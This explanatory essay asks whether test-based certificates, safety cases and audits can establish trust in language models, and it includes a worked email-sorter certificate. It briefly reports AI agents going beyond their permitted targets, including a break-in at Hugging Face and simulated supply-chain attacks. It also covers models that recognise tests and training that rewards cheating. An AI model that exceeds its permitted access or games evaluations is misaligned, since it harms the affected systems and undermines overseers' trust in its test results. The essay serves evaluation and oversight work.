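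It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour. Anthropic saw only modest effects in Claude Opus 4.8, but Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal representation of being tested and its safety-related behaviour changed. A high rate of awareness therefore removes the usual reason for assuming that a test result carries over to use, though it doesn't show that the result is wrong.

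### Learning from failures in use

A single failure in use can show that earlier tests missed something, and developers can then test for it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI afterwards wrote a test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted targets when its task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

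A perfect score on that test doesn't show that Astra will stay within its permitted limits in other kinds of situations. Forkast reports that in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra successfully attacked the software supply chain, the shared code that other programs rely on. It wrote malicious code, created fake identities and put malware into code repositories, which shows that it is able to do serious damage.

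A long record without failures also covers only the conditions in which people collected it. OpenAI added a statement to Astra's system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Even the rate of a known failure can change while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that the rate for a typical category of failure varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next, though OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of the variation. They warn that their forecasts may not hold when a model gains new ways to act, because past conversations may not contain the requests that would expose the new risks.

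## What a certificate based on tests would need

A company considering a language model may have plenty of test scores but nobody who will take responsibility for what they mean in its own business. A *certificate* would fill that gap. It is a statement by an accountable party that a named system has a stated property, within a stated scope and with a stated confidence. Researchers disagree about whether tests alone can support such a statement.

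### Random samples from a defined domain

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, make the strongest claim for tests. They were responding to a draft of the EU AI Act. They argue that a trustworthy AI decision system differs from a carelessly assembled one only in how precisely its makers defined its field of use and whether they tested it statistically on that field. Doms works for TÜV Austria, which sells certification, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

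They require three things. Suppose an online shop wants a language model to sort its customers' emails among six departments.

1. The shop must define the domain as a procedure for drawing one random example at a time, which Nessler and colleagues call the *technical distribution*. "Customer emails" is too vague. "Any English message that reaches the address on the website, except automatic replies" is much better, because two people who had no part in the project would draw from the same pool.
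2. It must set minimum performance requirements and derive them from the harm that errors would do. A question about sizes can wait a day in the wrong department, but a report of an unauthorized payment can't.
3. It must test the sorter on independent random draws from the technical distribution.

The third requirement is that no information about the test examples may reach the training process, whether through the data or through what the engineers know. Nessler and colleagues therefore reject a fixed test set for certification, because once money depends on such a set, nobody can rule out that some of its examples influence training. They also oppose legal rules on the make-up of training data, because a representative training set doesn't ensure that the finished model treats people fairly, which only a test of that model can show.

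A failure rate measured this way applies only to a particular system in a particular domain. Nessler and colleagues compare AI systems to a kitchen knife, whose chance of failing to cut a vegetable would probably differ between private households in Europe and in China. The rate also applies to only one version of the system, although they think a certificate could remain valid after a few small, controlled updates.

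The statistics are sound, but the claim that nothing else separates trustworthy systems from careless ones is too strong. Suppose two sorters each misroute 2% of messages, but one makes its errors at random and the other only on messages from customers who write poor English. The second is worse, and the shop will notice only if it measures errors for that group. Nessler and colleagues would add this to the performance requirements, which is reasonable, but the certificate then depends on someone having foreseen the problem.

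### Two meanings of "guarantee"

Potts appears to take the opposite position in the Stanford lecture with the even/odd models. He says that no amount of behavioural testing can guarantee what a system will be like, because testers are limited to the examples they chose to construct. Anyone who releases a model after limited testing has to wait and see how it handles unfamiliar cases.

Nessler and colleagues' testers, however, draw their examples at random instead of constructing them, so the result doesn't depend on which examples they happened to think of. That answers only half of Potts's objection. A random sample with no failures puts an upper limit on how often the sorter is likely to fail, but it doesn't show what the sorter will do with the next message. Nessler and colleagues use "guarantee" to mean that limit and its confidence level, whereas Potts means an assurance about the cases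 that nobody tried.

Potts's argument does not rule out a certificate that, with 95% confidence, a specific version of a system fails on at most 2% of inputs in a stated domain. Nessler and colleagues treat such a statement as the core of trustworthiness, whereas Potts denies that tests alone can show that a system is fit for a given use. This disagreement hardly matters for sorting emails, since the shop can tolerate a known share of errors. It matters where a single failure would be intolerable, but certifying a system for such a use usually requires too many tests to be practical.

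Neither position supports a certificate for open-ended use. Nessler and colleagues consider only one broad use of ChatGPT and similar assistants certifiable, the response to typical first prompts. Users who dislike an answer rephrase their request and try again. In effect they search through everything the model can produce, and a random sample of prompts doesn't predict what a determined search will find. A tester could still check that an assistant doesn't produce unethical material that nobody asked for. Potts's objection applies even more directly, because open-ended use consists largely of unfamiliar cases. The internal analysis he recommends instead has so far explained only small parts of what models do.

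### How other fields certify what they cannot test fully

Butler and Finelli showed that ordinary testing cannot demonstrate the failure rates that aviation requires. Aviation authorities therefore certify software largely by how its developers made it. The standard they accept, DO-178C, assigns software to one of five levels according to the worst consequence of a failure, and sets more objectives for the higher levels. Developers have to trace requirements to the code that implements them and to the tests that check them. At the highest level, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Meeting these objectives doesn't yield a failure rate, but the authorities accept a disciplined process as grounds for confidence instead.

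Little of this applies to language models. Their developers can document their data and reviews, but they can't trace a requirement to a line of code, because nobody wrote the parameters to meet a requirement. Nessler and colleagues draw the same contrast between functions that people write and functions that an optimization procedure finds. They complain that the draft AI Act demanded a huge volume of documentation without setting any testable level of quality.

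Medicines are a closer parallel, which Nessler and colleagues also use. Nobody can work out all of a drug's effects from its formula, so regulators rely on randomized trials with patients who meet written criteria, and approve the drug for a stated use. They keep collecting reports after approval because trials miss rare harms. A trial that gives a drug to 3,000 patients has only about a one-in-four chance of including at least one case of a harm that affects one in 10,000.

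Approval is therefore provisional. Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib in 2004, five years after its approval in the United States, when a further trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The drug had not changed in those five years, whereas a developer may replace a language model within weeks.

For automated vehicles, the obvious evidence is distance driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how much of it a manufacturer would need. People driving in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality, as the $3/m$ rule also implies:

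$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If fatalities do occur, estimating their rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before release and that manufacturers also need other methods.

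Test miles on public roads at least involve real traffic, but the developer of a language model has to show separately that the test inputs resemble those the model will receive in use.

### Safety cases

A certificate that rests on several kinds of evidence needs an argument that together they are enough. Engineers call this a *safety case*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace them to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for developers of the most advanced models to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

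A safety case divides one main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each of them. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends drawing the result as a chart and allows, but does not require, a probability for each claim. For the online shop, the main claim might be that the shop can let the model sort its English emails without serious harm to customers. The doubts in the table are invented for the example.

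| Supporting claim | Evidence | Reviewers' doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The sorter rarely misses reports of unauthorized payments | a test on a random sample | 5% |
| Next year's messages will resemble the sampled ones | records from earlier years, weekly checks | 10% |
| Staff find missed reports before customers lose money | a trial with planted messages | 5% |

If $d_i$ is the doubt about claim $i$, then

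$$P(\text{at least one claim is false}) \le \sum_i d_i = 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.20$$

This holds however the doubts are related. An unlimited number of tests would remove the first doubt but still leave a total of up to 15%, so the shop should spend its effort on the second claim. The doubts are still judgements, though, and adding them up doesn't make them more accurate.

The sum also leaves out any danger that nobody listed. Anthropic, which has published sketches of safety cases for AI, thinks that mathematically guaranteeing a system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible. It says that a safety case should still make a clear, checkable argument, ideally one that the probability of catastrophe is below some limit, and that a full case could run to hundreds of pages.

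In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents with its agents, OpenAI set out what a safety case for training should contain in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper concerns reinforcement learning, the stage at which a developer rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

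The technical part covers three layers of protection:

1. Developers should repair training tasks that reward cheating. They should also measure whether the model recognizes tests, and set thresholds at which this blocks further progress.
2. They should contain the model in secured test environments, attack those environments themselves to find gaps, and keep records of the model's actions that nobody can alter.
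3. They should monitor the model during training. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

The organizational part is closer to what a certificate needs. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that another member of staff must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent, which the training team must answer. The senior leaders who review the case, such as the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. Auditors must get enough access to check that the argument is valid, and a newly found flaw that could invalidate it must trigger a plan to pause all the affected runs.

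The dissent is probably the most useful of these rules, because it makes someone responsible for finding what the authors left out. But the people with a veto work for OpenAI. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. Approval therefore means that a training run may continue, and customers can't take it as assurance about the finished product. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers the guidelines far better than current practice but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because they rely on listing risks.

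By November 2026, OpenAI had begun to use safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees, and public release. A model must have a safety review before it moves to the next stage. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

### What current law requires

For *high-risk* systems, such as those that select job applicants, the version of the EU AI Act that became law in 2024 partly meets Nessler and colleagues' demands. Article 9 requires providers to test these systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use.

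However, the Act lets the provider set the thresholds and doesn't require a random test sample. Article 10 requires data to be "sufficiently representative". Nessler and colleagues call this phrase meaningless for a test set unless the set was drawn at random from a well-defined distribution after training. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, providers assess their own systems. A certificate from an outside body lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

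The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then they won't affect the online shop, because the list of high-risk uses includes classifying emergency calls but not sorting customers' emails. For the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 requires evaluations that include adversarial testing, but it doesn't require a certificate.

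Illinois has gone further on audits with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed in July 2026. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, the strictest requirements apply to companies that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and pay independent auditors to check their compliance every year. New York's law requires only one audit, when a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

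National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says that the public will see redacted summaries of the audits, while the state's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive the full reports. According to LegiScan's summary of *IL SB0315*, the law also sets rules for access to information and for keeping records. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. As of December 2026, Illinois therefore does not yet require any developer to have such an audit.

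Unlike testers, the auditors must determine whether developers follow their own stated protocols, as Akerman, another law firm, explains. The law prescribes the topics a framework must cover, but a developer that sets itself loose limits could pass its audit while a competitor with stricter limits fails. TechNet, an industry group, objected during the debate that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements. That objection is strong if a framework promises "adequate" safeguards, but much weaker if the framework fixes a sampling method and a maximum failure rate in advance.

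Documents for such an audit already exist. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under the EU AI Act and California's 2025 law on frontier AI, as well as some risks from models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Two other California bills from 2025 dealt with certifiers directly, but neither had become law by the end of that year. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private organizations to certify AI models, and that certified developers gain a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of conduct. The bills complement each other, because a certifier whose clients gain legal protection by passing has a reason to be lenient and so needs oversight.

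### A specimen certificate for sorting emails

The online shop could write a certificate whose limited claims both Potts and Nessler et al. could accept. Suppose the shop receives 200,000 messages a month, about 1% of which report a payment the customer didn't authorize. For three months, the sorter runs on all incoming messages while staff keep sorting them by hand. The results below are invented.

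| Entry | Text of the certificate |
|---|---|
| System | Sorter 3.2, consisting of one fixed model, its instructions and the list of six departments |
| Domain | English messages to the address on the shop's website, except automatic replies; no claim about messages written to manipulate the sorter |
| Sampling method | The auditor drew 30,000 messages at random from those that arrived between 1 September and 30 November 2026, after the sorter had processed them |
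| Failure A | The sorter picks the wrong department. Two readers judge each message without seeing the sorter's choice, and a third settles disagreements |
| Failure B | The sorter sends a report of an unauthorized payment anywhere but to the fraud team |
| Bound | Failure A: 540 cases, so at most 2% of messages. Failure B: no cases among 310 reports, so at most 1% of reports. Confidence is 95% for each |
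| Auditor's access | The complete mailbox, the sorter's logs and a working copy of version 3.2 |
| Monitoring | Staff check 600 random messages a week and suspend the sorter if they find 20 or more errors. The fraud team records every report that reaches it late |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or at once if the shop changes the system, the departments or the way customers send messages |

The rarer failure determines the sample size. A sample of 3,000 messages would include only about 30 reports of unauthorized payments, and even if all 30 were handled correctly, the failure rate could still be almost 10%. With 310 reports, all handled correctly, the upper limit on the failure rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/310}$, or just under 1%. If a reader needs 20 seconds for each message, two readers need about 330 hours for the whole sample, which is feasible for a medium-sized company.

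A limit of 1% still allows the sorter to misplace up to 20 of the 2,000 reports that arrive each month. The shop has to decide before the test whether that is tolerable, based on how quickly its staff find misplaced reports and how much a delay harms the customer.

The shop and the auditor also have to decide, before they see the data, whether the 95% confidence applies to each limit or to both together. Each limit has a 5% risk of error, so the risk that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%. If the shop wanted 95% confidence in both together, it could require 97.5% for each. The limit for unauthorized payments would then rise to about 1.2%, and the sorter would miss a 1% target with the same results.

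The auditor draws the sample after the sorter has sorted the messages, so the sorter can't treat the audited messages differently from the rest. This removes the problem of evaluation awareness without having to measure it. The auditor also doesn't need access to the model's internal states to check these claims, though analysing those states might suggest which groups of customers to check separately.

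The weekly checks are good at catching a general decline. If the error rate doubled from 1.8% to 3.6%, about two in three weekly samples would contain 20 or more errors, while fewer than one in a hundred would give a false alarm at the original rate. The checks are much worse at catching missed fraud reports, because 600 messages contain only about six fraud reports. If the sorter began to miss 5% of them, each weekly sample would have only a 26% chance of containing a missed one, so the certificate also relies on the fraud team's records.

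Its weakest point is that the sample covers only September to November, while the certificate runs through the January returns and the summer sales, when customers write about other things. The shop could sample for a full year before issuing the certificate, or give the certificate an earlier expiry date. Otherwise it has to assume that the messages won't change much, which is the largest doubt in the safety case above.

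### The same form for a general assistant

A developer who tried to fill in this form for an assistant like ChatGPT would get stuck at the second entry.

| Entry | Can the developer fill it in? |
|---|---|
| System | Yes, by fixing the model, its standing instructions and its tools, though the websites that the tools reach will still change |
| Domain | No, because nobody can specify how to draw a random example of everything that people may ask |
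| Sampling method | Only for past use of an existing product |
| Failure | Only for particular kinds of misbehaviour |
| Bound | Only for those kinds, within the sampled use |
| Auditor's access | Yes |
| Monitoring | In part, because many failures leave no trace that the developer can recognize |
| Expiry | A date is easy to write down but hard to justify |

The developer could define the domain as all the prompts that users sent in October. This definition is precise, and OpenAI's replay of past conversations shows that such a sample can be informative. But it covers only October's users and the product they had then, so it may miss the new requests people make when a model gains new abilities. Williams and colleagues gave the same warning about their own forecasts.

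Failure is hard to define completely, even for a fixed set of prompts. Nessler and colleagues argue that the risks of an assistant depend on its intended user. Designers of a car's navigation system can assume an experienced driver who will notice an impassable road, whereas users of an app that identifies mushrooms may eat what it recommends. A general assistant has both kinds of user, often asking the same question, and an answer about mushrooms that is good enough for a botanist can be dangerous for someone who plans to eat them.

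A developer could avoid this problem by counting every unsatisfactory answer as a failure, but the resulting bound would have little value. It would combine clumsy birthday poems and fatal medical advice into one rate, which would mostly reflect the poems. Separate bounds for separate harms are more useful, but the worst harms are so rare that their bounds would be too loose to reassure anyone, and the list would omit any harms nobody had thought of.

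Of these requirements, developers have recently made the most progress on the auditor's access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026 with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, the assessors can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims, including that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developer's safeguards and that models haven't attempted this during internal use.

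OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns only from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. They still give Apollo much better access than an outsider gets through a public interface. But access can't supply the missing domain, and Apollo's four claims concern particular dangers, not the assistant's general fitness for use.

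The developer can issue narrow certificates, such as one for factual answers to typical first prompts in English, or one for sorting a particular shop's emails. A buyer with one of those tasks would have a basis for relying on the assistant. The certificates don't add up to a general one, because users move between tasks within a single conversation, and the screen doesn't show when they have moved beyond what was tested.
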